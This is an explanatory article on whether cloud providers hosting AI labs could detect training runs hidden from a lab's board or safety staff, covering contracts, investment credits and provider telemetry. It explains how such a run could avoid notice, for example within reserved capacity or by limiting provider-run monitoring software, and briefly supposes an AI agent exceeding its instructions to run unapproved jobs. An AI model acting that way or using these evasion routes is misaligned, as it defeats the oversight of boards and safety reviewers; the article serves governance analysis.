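# What cloud providers can see of AI labs' training runs

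## Secret AI projects and the companies that host them

Most companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, do not own the computers they train them on. Labs such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, buy capacity in data centres run by cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several of these providers also invest in the labs and sell competing models.

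Labs' reliance on cloud providers may make it harder to keep an AI project secret. If a lab's leaders wanted to build a powerful model without telling their board or their safety staff, they would have to build it on another company's machines, and that company might find out. Whether it would depends on what the data-centre operator logs, who reads the logs and what the contracts forbid. It also depends on what "secret" means, since the word covers at least four different situations.

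### What a training run is, and why labs rent

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. A training run is one continuous job that creates or changes them. In the basic form, a program feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly the model predicted it, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, then repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. The long run that creates a model from scratch usually costs the most. Later runs alter the model, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests, and some cost a tiny fraction as much. A secret project could involve either kind of run.

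Some arithmetic explains the size of the machines. In 2023 the US government, in Executive Order 14110 (since revoked), set 10^26 arithmetic operations as the level above which a developer had to report a training run. Labs train on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A common accelerator of that period, Nvidia's H100, can perform about 10^15 operations a second on paper and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. A single chip would therefore need

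10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 7,900 years. With 25,000 chips the same run takes about 116 days, and with 100,000 it takes 29, if the chips stay equally busy. Newer chips are faster, but labs have spent the gain on bigger runs. Nor can the chips work apart from one another. They have to combine their corrections to the weights again and again during the run, which requires very fast links between them, so they usually sit in one building or on one campus.

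In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of the role providers could play in AI regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues write that such data centres usually contain tens of thousands of accelerators. They say developers often rent because of the upfront cost and the economies of scale.

OpenAI spent much of 2025 scouting sites for its own data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relays reporting by The Information. But lenders would have charged OpenAI a significant premium, and they offered much better terms when a safer tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. OpenAI had hoped that a site in Milam County, Texas, would be its first self-built data centre, but it compromised with the Japanese investor SoftBank. SoftBank's energy company, SB Energy, builds and operates the campus, while OpenAI decides how to group and connect the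 chips and how to power and cool them. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a much larger lease from SB Energy followed in August 2026.

Anthropic is moving in a similar direction. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company plans to set up its own data centres. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which summarises the same reporting, describes a strategy named Anthropic Direct in which outside partners supply the real estate and power and run the site day to day, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. The data centres would therefore not be entirely Anthropic's own. "Someone else's computers" can mean anything from capacity in a public cloud to a campus that another company built to the lab's design and that outside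 staff operate.

### Who hosts whom in late 2026

The best public account of a lab's hosts is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) says that the cloud companies own the data centres and chips that Anthropic's models run on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the company, and The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reported in April that Anthropic still regarded Amazon as its most important cloud partner. Anthropic trains Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and has written its own software layer to spread the work among them.

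Newer and smaller companies have joined the list. In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent about 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia from Nscale, a London company founded in 2024. That is as much power as about 345,000 American homes use. International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* also describes a contract for a data centre in Norway with Volta Infra, a start-up then seven months old, and a reported contract with the cloud provider Fluidstack. Some of this capacity is not available yet. The Nscale machines, for example, should come online in late 2027. According to ITPro's *Reports*, Nscale's first customer for the same campus was Microsoft, which also hosts Anthropic.

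OpenAI used only Microsoft's Azure cloud until the summer of 2024, when it began using Oracle's, and it signed with Google the following spring. Both dates come from Reporter.gr's *WSJ*, a Greek summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Reuters. By January 2026 OpenAI was also using Amazon's cloud, though not the AI chips that Amazon and Google design, according to Sowa's *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju*, which cites CNBC. It had also just signed with the chip company Cerebras. The latest addition is TensorWave, which will supply 457 megawatts of capacity built on AMD's chips over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

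Three large developers, Google, Meta and xAI, mostly host themselves. Google designs its own accelerators and runs them in its own data centres. In 2024, Heim and colleagues used Meta as their example of a company that supplies computing mainly to itself. xAI develops the Grok models and is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. It has enough capacity to rent some to a direct competitor, Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the agreements, under which Anthropic will use SpaceXAI's Nvidia chips into 2029.

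When Google trains a model in its own data centre, no outside company is hosting the work, so the argument about what hosts can discover applies only to labs that rent computing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. (Heim and colleagues want regulators to treat in-house suppliers as providers anyway, so that no developer can escape the rules by classing its computing as internal.) The companies that host these labs are rarely disinterested. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, describes its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

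A hidden training run would also be surrounded by a lot of legitimate work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use rather than to serving customers. Anthropic treats its computing as one pool for all of these purposes and does not publish how it divides it.

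### Why a hidden project would matter

Nearly all the checks that labs have set up on themselves depend on somebody knowing that a project exists. Safety staff test models before release. Directors can question a plan or replace the chief executive. Outside evaluators, whom Anthropic has promised to embed in the company, can examine the models they know about.

Some of these arrangements are elaborate. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, in this case the responsible development of advanced AI. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect and remove directors who will make up a majority of the board. The seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally.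 Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely and that, with the employees on their side, they can overrule the trust. He may be right, but even a fully independent director can't object to a project they don't know about.

A few insiders who hid a project from all of these people could train a new model without running the safety tests. They could also alter an existing model to secretly serve their interests and use it inside the company. Neither plan requires a public release, which is when outsiders would normally be able to examine a model. Governments would struggle to notice because, as Heim and colleagues point out, they often rely on what companies choose to report about their own frontier development.

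### Four meanings of "secret"

Labs don't publicly announce everything they are training, or always say where they are training it, which is ordinary commercial practice. When news of the Nscale contract leaked, a spokesperson for Nscale told ITPro that the company could not confirm the details. Nscale still knew about its own contract, and keeping it from the press did not by itself hide it from anyone with a duty to oversee Anthropic.

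Labs may also keep a project secret from most of their own staff, because employees change jobs and talk to reporters. This is common in technology companies and often harmless. It is more serious if the lab also excludes safety staff whose review its own rules require.

A project hidden from the board is more serious. The chief executive is often a director (at Anthropic, both Dario and Daniela Amodei are), so in practice the executives would be hiding the project from the other directors, who have the power to stop them. An outside witness would be most useful in this case.

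Finally, a project can be hidden from the lab's own leadership. A handful of engineers could use the lab's rented machines for a job that the chief executive doesn't know about. So could an intruder with stolen passwords or, conceivably, an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. A provider that noticed such a job could call the lab's executives, who would want to know. But if the executives are hiding a project from the board, the provider would be calling the people responsible for hiding it.

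The term "secret project" best describes a project hidden from people entitled to know about it, such as the board, the safety staff or most employees. A model is not a secret project just because the lab hasn't announced it.

### The claim in five premises

Heim and colleagues argue that providers could be a first line of detection when developers break the rules. Their proposal depends on new laws that would require providers to keep records, verify what their customers do and, in some cases, cut them off. The stronger claim about secret projects is that outside hosting alone, without any such duty, makes a second company aware of a project that the lab's leaders want to keep secret. That awareness can protect people only if five things are true.

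1. The project runs on a provider's machines.
2. It leaves traces there. These might be records of chips, hours, power and network traffic, or they might be invoices, repair requests and conversations between engineers.
3. Someone can interpret the traces, and can tell, for example, a training run from the work of answering customers' questions.
4. That person can tell that somebody is hiding the project. This is a fact about who in the lab knows what, and it is separate from the fact that the project exists.
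5. That person has a reason to speak and a way to do it, which includes someone to tell who is not in on the secret.

Premises 1 to 4 concern whether the provider is aware of the project, which requires that someone there with the authority to act understands that it exists and that it is being kept secret from people entitled to know. Premise 5 concerns what happens next, because a provider that knows and keeps quiet doesn't help the lab's board. The uncertainty also compounds across the premises. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of being true given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%.

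## Renting, investment credits and joint management of computing

A cloud provider can't always detect a hidden training run from billing, because under many contracts an extra run doesn't change the lab's bill.

Labs get computing from cloud providers in three ways, and one partnership can include all of them. Labs can rent computing by the hour or reserve it years in advance. They can receive it as an investment, when a provider buys a stake in the lab and pays partly in computing. Or a provider can build a cluster (a large group of connected chips) to suit one lab's needs, with staff from both companies designing, running or repairing it together.

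At the provider, account managers negotiate with the lab and take its orders, while finance staff send the invoices, record the revenue and forecast how much capacity the lab will want next year. Neither group needs to look at the lab's code or data to do its job, so almost everything they know about a project comes from orders, invoices and conversation.

### Renting by the hour

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spent 2024 studying the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), cites the US government's standard definition of cloud computing, in which customers draw on a shared pool of machines that they can take and release quickly, with very little contact with the provider. In this kind of on-demand rental, a customer starts some machines, pays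 for the hours they run and switches them off.

Renting servers on demand works well for a company that needs forty servers for a week. A lab that wants tens of thousands of connected accelerators can't count on finding them available. FTC staff cite reports that some AI developers were waiting months for servers with AI chips in 2023.

Labs still buy some computing at fairly short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $10 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $5 billion on computing secured through short-term commitments. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts. Staff at the provider have to arrange a purchase of that size, so they learn how many chips the lab wants, which type, and from what date. They might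 also ask what the chips are for, though the lab can just answer "research".

### Renting in advance

Most of the money is in long contracts, which use reserved capacity and committed spending. With reserved capacity, the provider sets aside particular machines, or a fixed number of them, and charges for them even when they are idle. With committed spending, the customer promises to spend a set amount over a period and may be free to decide what to buy. According to FTC staff, labs could spend their committed funds on training, answering users' requests or storing data. Many contracts combine committed spending with a schedule of capacity.

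Labs accept these terms because they get priority and a lower price. At the time of the FTC study, Google publicly offered discounts of around 56% on certain GPU machines to customers who committed for three years. Some discounts that providers gave partner labs were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but FTC staff did not compare them with those other big customers had negotiated privately.

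Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036 and must pay the difference if it spends less. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* calls this a true-up provision and says Anthropic can't cancel the contract unless Amazon commits a material breach. Anthropic's contract with Google has similar terms. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes a draft prospectus, seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic told investors, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference".

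In simplified form, let M be the minimum and U the value of everything the lab uses, at contract prices, over the life of the contract. The lab pays whichever is larger. A new project that costs c therefore raises the lab's total payment by

max(U + c, M) − max(U, M),

which is zero as long as U + c stays below M. A lab that has promised more than it can use gets the extra project for nothing. One that has already passed its minimum pays full price.

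### A $7.2 million project

Suppose that a few people at a lab want 5,000 chips for 30 days, and that a chip costs $2 an hour. The price is an assumption. Real ones are confidential, and Anthropic blacked out the price per group of chips in the contracts it published with its prospectus, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The project uses

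5,000 × 30 × 24 = 3.6 million chip-hours,

which comes to $7.2 million. On Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their paper speed, that is about 5 × 10^24 operations, or a twentieth of the level at which US developers once had to report a training run. It probably isn't enough to build a frontier model from scratch. It is plenty for altering one that already exists.

If the lab places a new order for these chips, the provider's account manager sees the number of chips, the dates and the location, and finance staff send an invoice for $7.2 million. They don't know what the project is, but they know that the lab ordered extra chips this month.

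Suppose the lab has promised to spend $1 billion this year and is on course to use only $900 million. The project raises its usage to $907.2 million, so the payment that makes up the shortfall falls from $100 million to $92.8 million, and the provider still receives $1 billion. Finance staff can still see the project as a slight rise in metered usage, but because it brings in no extra money, nobody has a reason to look for it.

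Under a reservation even the rise disappears. A block of 100,000 chips at the same price costs $144 million for the 30 days, whether the chips do public work, secret work or nothing. The project takes 5% of the block and adds nothing to the bill. An account manager who reads only orders and invoices could not tell this month from the last one. (Engineers who monitor the machines might, because busy chips draw more power than idle ones, but in a lab that keeps its chips busy anyway there may be little to notice.)

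Reserved blocks are therefore the best place to hide a project from the people who handle the money. Anthropic already treats its computing as one pool for research and customers, so it can move 5,000 chips between the two uses without a provider's approval.

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told investors that it has consistently had more customer demand than available computing. A hidden project would therefore have to take chips from other work, and colleagues may notice that their own jobs are waiting longer. The lab could order 5,000 replacement chips. The account manager would see that order, but the lab could honestly say that it needs the chips for customers, and nothing in the order would point to the project that caused the shortage.

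A much larger project is harder to fit within the existing block. If it needed 80,000 of the 100,000 chips, the lab would have to stop most of its other work or order another block. The provider would certainly know about a second block, but it couldn't tell from the order alone what the lab intended to do with it or whether the lab's directors had approved the plan.

### Computing as an investment

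A provider that buys a stake in a lab can pay in cash or in investment credits, which give the lab a right to use the provider's cloud. The provider sets a balance, each chip-hour the lab uses reduces it, and when the balance runs out the lab has to pay or find more funding.

The early partnerships often reached a similar result with a promise attached to the investment. By January 2025, according to the public reports that FTC staff collected, the sums were these:

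| Partnership | Investment in the lab | Lab's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The Amazon figure excludes any promise attached to the second half of Amazon's investment. Anthropic had agreed to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff call this pattern circular spending because part of the investment returns to the investor as cloud revenue. They note that the provider is, to a significant extent, investing by supplying computing.

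Cash that comes with a commitment to buy cloud services is still more flexible than credits. A lab can spend the cash on salaries today and meet the commitment later out of revenue, while credits buy only computing from the company that issued them. This makes the balance of a credit account unusually informative. When an ordinary customer has paid in advance, the provider mostly wants to be sure that it can deliver. A provider that has invested in the lab also wants to know how fast the lab is using its credits, since that affects when the lab will need more money and whether the stake is likely to gain value. The provider's finance staff therefore have a reason to check the balance each month and ask about sudden changes.

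Suppose that a lab holds $1 billion in credits and keeps 100,000 chips running at $2 an hour. It uses $4.8 million a day, so the balance lasts about 208 days. If the lab runs the 5,000-chip project on top of that, its daily use rises by 5% for a month and the credits run out about a day and a half sooner. A careful analyst could find that change in a spreadsheet, but it would not stand out against growth like Anthropic's, whose quarterly computing costs went from $5.6 billion in the spring of 2026 to about $10 billion in the summer. If the lab instead moved chips to the project from other work, the balance would fall at the same rate as before.

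The people who watch the investment may also not talk to the people who handle the cloud account. One provider said publicly that different teams had decided on its investment and negotiated the cloud commitment. But the internal documents that FTC staff obtained suggest that several of the companies saw investments and cloud commitments as linked, and one provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnerships.

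The same documents contain a reason for providers not to monitor labs closely. One provider believed it could resell the machines it had built for its partner lab, or use them itself, if the lab ran out of money. A provider with that fallback has less at stake in how the lab uses its computing than an ordinary investor would.

### Notes that pay the rent

The closest equivalent to credits in the 2026 contracts is Anthropic's agreement with Broadcom, the company that produces Google's TPUs. The agreement took effect in March and allows Broadcom to take up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic may use the notes only to cover the quarterly fees it owes Broadcom for leased equipment. The contract, as quoted by Rijo, provides that "in no event shall any amount drawn on a Note be paid in cash".

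Broadcom supplies equipment and receives notes from Anthropic in place of rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Unlike credits, the notes are debt, and Broadcom is a chip supplier rather than a cloud company. But both arrangements give the lab funding that it can only use as computing.

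The notes give an investor less chance of noticing a secret project than credits do. A credit balance falls as computing is used, whereas Anthropic draws on the notes when rent is due, and the rent depends on what it has leased. Broadcom could therefore know the exact balance without knowing whether the chips had been used that quarter.

Other funding has similar triggers. Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a computing capacity milestone, according to Mint. Anthropic redacted the capacity figures. Google has tied $20 billion of further investment to performance targets, according to Bloomberg reporting in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. These investors have good reason to monitor how much capacity Anthropic takes and how much revenue it earns, but they can do so without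 distinguishing one training run from another.

Press accounts disagree on how much Amazon has invested so far. Mint reports $13 billion, with an option for another $20 billion, while Bloomberg reports about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come. Both add up to $33 billion, so Bloomberg probably counts a $5 billion instalment as already paid and Mint does not. Amazon has little formal access for an investor of this size. Its shares carry no votes, and it has neither a director nor an observer on Anthropic's board. Like Google and Microsoft, it also resells Claude to its own cloud customers, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). That visibility covers Anthropic's sales, so it would not extend to a project with no customers.

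### Clusters built for one lab

In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI". It described the machine as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed in the world. Amazon's later and much larger Rainier campus exists to train and run Anthropic's models.

A provider can dedicate a cluster "exclusively" to one lab and still run it entirely with its own staff. Compute is co-managed, or provided "in collaboration", when people from both companies design, run or repair the machines. Exclusive use and co-management often go together, since a provider that builds for one customer will want that customer's advice.

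Years before such a cluster runs its first job, account teams have to know how many chips the lab wants, how much power they will draw and how the lab wants them connected. The plans also reveal something about the lab's ambitions. For instance, training across several sites needs unusually fast links between data centres, and FTC staff found internal documents in which at least one partnership discussed such networking.

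Once the cluster is running, the provider's account team has less information about what the lab is doing. If the lab pays for the whole cluster, the provider doesn't need to count individual jobs for billing, and the lab can run a secret project on chips it already has. The provider's engineers may still work alongside the lab's every day, and they could learn things that billing records don't show.

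In some newer arrangements, Anthropic leases chips for buildings that others operate, and even the planning is split among several parties. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, with Broadcom backing the debt. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion in October. The lender knows the payments, the chip supplier knows the equipment and the building's operator knows the power supply, but no one outside Anthropic necessarily has all of this information.

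### What Anthropic has promised

Anthropic's figures changed repeatedly in the autumn of 2026. Reuters saw a confidential draft of the prospectus in September. Anthropic published the document on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November. The minimum payments to the three big clouds, which Anthropic owes however little it uses, developed as follows (in billions of dollars):

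| Provider | September draft | 26 October | Early November | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | 121.3 | 2033 |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 | 110 | 2036 |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | 47.2 to 49.2 | 2033 |

The November figures for Google and Microsoft come from TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, a Brazilian report that compares the filings, and the one for Amazon comes from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The minimums total at least $278.5 billion. According to Sean, Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity.

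These commitments grew quickly. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI's Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to take up to a million TPUs from Google, and gave the deal's value only as "tens of billions of dollars". The following month Anthropic committed $30 billion to Microsoft's cloud. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates an agreement with Google and Broadcom to 6 April 2026 and one with Amazon to 20 April.

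Anthropic signed contracts with SpaceXAI between May and October 2026 that UA.News values at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. The September draft put the figure at $84.5 billion, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice. A lab that can leave this easily has a rather different relationship with its host than a lab that must pay $110 billion regardless.

Lambda, one of the smaller providers, has contracts worth $41.3 billion through 2034. The largest is a $34.9 billion contract with Anthropic, which either company may now end because a deadline for leasing a facility passed without a lease. Anthropic says it doesn't currently intend to end the contract.

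### Why the totals differ

Newspapers have published totals for Anthropic's commitments ranging from $518 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because they count different things.

Reuters' figure of $518 billion comes from the September draft and covers six partners. The sums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, plus $161.2 billion in equipment leases connected with Broadcom, come to $413.7 billion, almost exactly the 80% that Reuters called non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Adding $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI and $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD gives $518.2 billion. So the total seems to include a lot of money that Anthropic might never have to pay.

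Fortune's range of $542 billion to $567 billion combines $417 billion in agreements with another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to take between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz and Tom's Hardware both estimated roughly $800 billion, and MarketWatch estimated $807 billion. They calculated their own totals because the October prospectus contained no overall figure. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, MarketWatch's total mixes firm commitments with potential spending.

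Anthropic put its own total at $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027 and that much of the rest extends through 2045. The total covers purchases and leases, including leases that have not yet begun.

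The actual amount could be lower or higher than $895.4 billion. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion of that total is under arrangements that can be terminated or still depend on conditions. Without them, the total is roughly $682 billion. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* notes that the $895.4 billion also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed price.

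The exact total hardly matters for hiding a project. Amazon's minimum alone averages about $11 billion a year, and the 5,000-chip project would be less than 0.1% of that.

### What OpenAI has promised

Less is public about OpenAI, whose filing for a share sale is confidential. Its best-known contract is with Oracle, for $300 billion over five years. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. A week later, Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement with OpenAI, and in February 2026 the two companies said they would expand it by $100 billion over eight years. These sums come from the companies' announcements, and without the contracts, outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI must pay regardless of use, or on what terms it could withdraw.

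Microsoft was still OpenAI's largest supplier of computing in the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors examined in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs.

Microsoft used to see more of OpenAI's computing. From 2019 it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so anything OpenAI rented from a cloud should have appeared in Microsoft's accounts, and running a project with another provider would have broken the agreement. Now that OpenAI has several hosts, each can see its own invoices but may not see projects hosted by the others.

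Large new contracts are still hard to keep secret. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' reports to their own shareholders. Akamai, a cloud company, had disclosed its deal with Anthropic, a commitment of about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't name Akamai. If a lab needed a new provider for a very large secret project, that provider might announce the contract to its investors, though a $7.2 million order is far too small to be announced this way.

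## What a provider's systems and staff can see

A project that adds nothing to the bill can still appear in the provider's technical records. Providers measure the power their buildings draw, the temperature of the chips and the traffic on the network because they need these measurements to find faults. They can collect these records without reading the lab's code, data, model weights or outputs.

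How much of either a provider holds depends mainly on how much software it runs for the lab. A company that rents out a powered hall may not know what kind of chips are inside, while one that runs the lab's training software may have a log that lists every job by name.

### What providers already collect

For their study of providers, Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They also read the privacy policies of several, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips. They sorted the information that a provider might have into five groups:

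- Customer information, such as names, billing addresses and the times at which people log in.
- Billing information, such as the type of hardware and the hours of use.
- Cluster information, such as power consumption and traffic between servers.
- Server information, such as how busy the chips and their memory are.
- Workload information, which includes the code, the data and the hyperparameters (settings that the lab chooses for a run, such as how strongly each batch of data changes the weights).

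Providers already collected customer, billing and cluster information, and some also collected server information. They did not collect workload information, and they had generally designed their systems so that they couldn't inspect it.

According to a more detailed list in the same study, data on chip use is widely collected, but it is hard to collect when the customer rents a bare machine and runs all the software on it. Watching the weights change in memory would give a provider very direct evidence of training, but the study concludes that this isn't currently possible.

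Providers keep these records to bill correctly, catch fraud and repair machines. The interviewees also said they often use cluster and server records to understand what customers are running and improve their services. Staff therefore do look at the data, usually to find out why a job is slow.

### Space and power

At the lowest level of service, the provider supplies a building, electricity and cooling, and another company brings the machines. Anthropic's planned data centres would be close to this.

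The landlord meters the power that each hall or row of racks uses and monitors the cooling. It usually controls the doors, so it knows who came in and when. If it also supplies the external network connections, it can measure the traffic on them. It has no reason to know how busy a particular chip is, and it doesn't see job names.

Heim and colleagues cite EU rules that require owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed equipment to report their energy use, their incoming and outgoing traffic, and the total data they store and process. A landlord may have to ask its tenants for some of those numbers. But the totals cover a whole site, so they wouldn't reveal a 5,000-chip project on a campus of 100,000 chips.

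The landlord's staff can physically reach the disks, but they would have to steal or tamper with equipment to read the content on them. This access is therefore better understood as a security risk than as part of what a landlord knows.

### Bare machines

A provider of bare machines rents out whole servers that it owns, and the customer installs and runs the software. The provider knows which servers the lab has and for how long. Most servers also contain a small management computer that reports temperature, power and hardware faults, whatever operating system the customer runs.

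The provider also keeps control of the network, as Heim and colleagues point out. It can therefore record which servers exchange data, how much they send and when. In CoreWeave's machines, a separate card handles networking and security, and CoreWeave says this card exports its own logs and metrics. The export doesn't depend on the lab's operating system.

The provider doesn't automatically get a record of how busy each chip is, because the program that reads this normally runs inside the customer's system. It doesn't get the names of jobs either. It could technically restart a server with its own software and read any unencrypted disks, but that would kill the job, and the lab would notice.

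### Virtual machines

A provider can instead run a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the customer's operating system that presents the hardware as one or more virtual computers. Cloud companies use hypervisors to divide a server among several customers, but labs generally take entire servers.

Some providers use virtual machines for these customers anyway, though CoreWeave doesn't. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a rating of AI cloud providers, Nebius and Crusoe use them because they start faster and make it easier to manage storage and keep customers' networks apart.

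A hypervisor controls the memory of the virtual machines it runs, so without special protection the provider's software could read a job's data in memory while the job runs. Providers normally use the hypervisor to allocate hardware and measure processor, disk and network use.

*Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) describes a system that monitors GPU jobs from the host machine. It combines events from the GPUs with records from eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the core of the operating system. In tests on distributed training jobs, the system detected spikes within five seconds and found the cause of a slowdown in another six to eight. Its diagnoses were right 81% to 88% of the time. Sampling 100 times a second used 1.21% of processor capacity, so the processing load alone wouldn't stop a provider from monitoring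 at this level all the time.

Whoever controls the host gets this view, which is the provider on a virtual machine and the lab on a bare-metal machine. The researchers were diagnosing congestion and interference, not trying to identify the model being trained.

### A managed cluster

Large training jobs need a scheduler, a program that keeps a queue of jobs and assigns servers to each one. Slurm is a common choice. Many clusters also use Kubernetes, which starts and supervises software across large numbers of machines. A lab can run this software itself or pay the provider to run some of it.

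CoreWeave's staff and software operate the part of Kubernetes that accepts commands, the database that stores the state of the cluster, and the scheduler. CoreWeave also supplies the operating system images and drivers, and runs the network and storage. The customer is responsible for its jobs and data. If a customer modifies the parts that CoreWeave manages, automated software changes them back.

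At this level, the provider's records include job names and users. CoreWeave has a dashboard that breaks down Slurm jobs by partition (a section of the cluster), account and user, and another for debugging a single job. Its log dashboards include users' requests to Kubernetes and the messages that running programs print.

Those messages are hard to classify as either usage records or content. A training program might print only "step 4,000 complete", or it might print the model's name, the data's location and samples of the model's answers. The provider's logging system stores the text either way. Strictly speaking, the text is the lab's output and therefore content, but engineers use it much as they use a temperature reading.

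CoreWeave is also a partial exception to the caveat about bare machines. Its Kubernetes clusters run on bare servers without a hypervisor, but it still has detailed records of chip use because it supplies the operating system and the monitoring tools. What a provider can see depends more on who runs the software on a machine than on the type of machine.

Other providers divide responsibility differently. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the customer responsible for controlling who can do what inside the cluster. If the customer replaces Crusoe's GPU management software with its own, or significantly changes Crusoe's version, it becomes responsible for that software too. A lab that wanted to limit what its provider can see could probably start with this software.

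### A managed training service

At the highest level, the lab hands a training job to a service that sets up the machines, runs the code and stores the results. Microsoft's version, Azure Machine Learning, saves snapshots, outputs and logs in the customer's storage account, and usually reads the training data from Microsoft's storage too.

The service also keeps a history of jobs. Microsoft says the data it may store includes the job's name and status, the name of the cluster, the number of processor cores and servers, and the tags and descriptions that users attach to models. It may also collect diagnostic information, including the names of datasets and experiments. It logs environment variables, short pieces of text that control how a program runs and sometimes contain training settings.

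Microsoft advises customers to "avoid including sensitive information such as user names or secret project names" in job names, because its support engineers may be able to see them. Customers can opt out of the collection of diagnostic data when they create a workspace.

Microsoft logs some information about the workload itself, which is more than the study by Heim and colleagues would suggest. But they mainly studied companies that rent out hardware, and a frontier lab with its own software, such as Anthropic, probably wouldn't train its largest models on a service like this. A small secret project might use it for convenience, although anyone careful enough to hide a project from the board could presumably also give it an unremarkable name.

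The table shows what a provider typically has at each level. A contract can change these defaults. The last row assumes the lab hasn't encrypted the content in a way that prevents the provider from reading it.

| Kind of record | Space and power | Bare machines | Virtual machines | Managed cluster | Managed training service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metering for the bill | Space and electricity | Servers and hours | Servers and hours | Servers and hours | Servers and hours, linked to jobs |
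| Power and temperature | By hall or rack | By server | By server | By server and chip | By server and chip |
| How busy the chips are | No | Only if the lab runs the provider's tools | Sometimes | Usually | Yes |
| Network traffic | Only on lines it supplies | Between servers and to the outside | Between servers and to the outside | The same, sometimes with details of chip-to-chip exchanges | Between servers and to the outside |
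| Storage volume | No | If it supplies the storage | If it supplies the storage | Yes | Yes |
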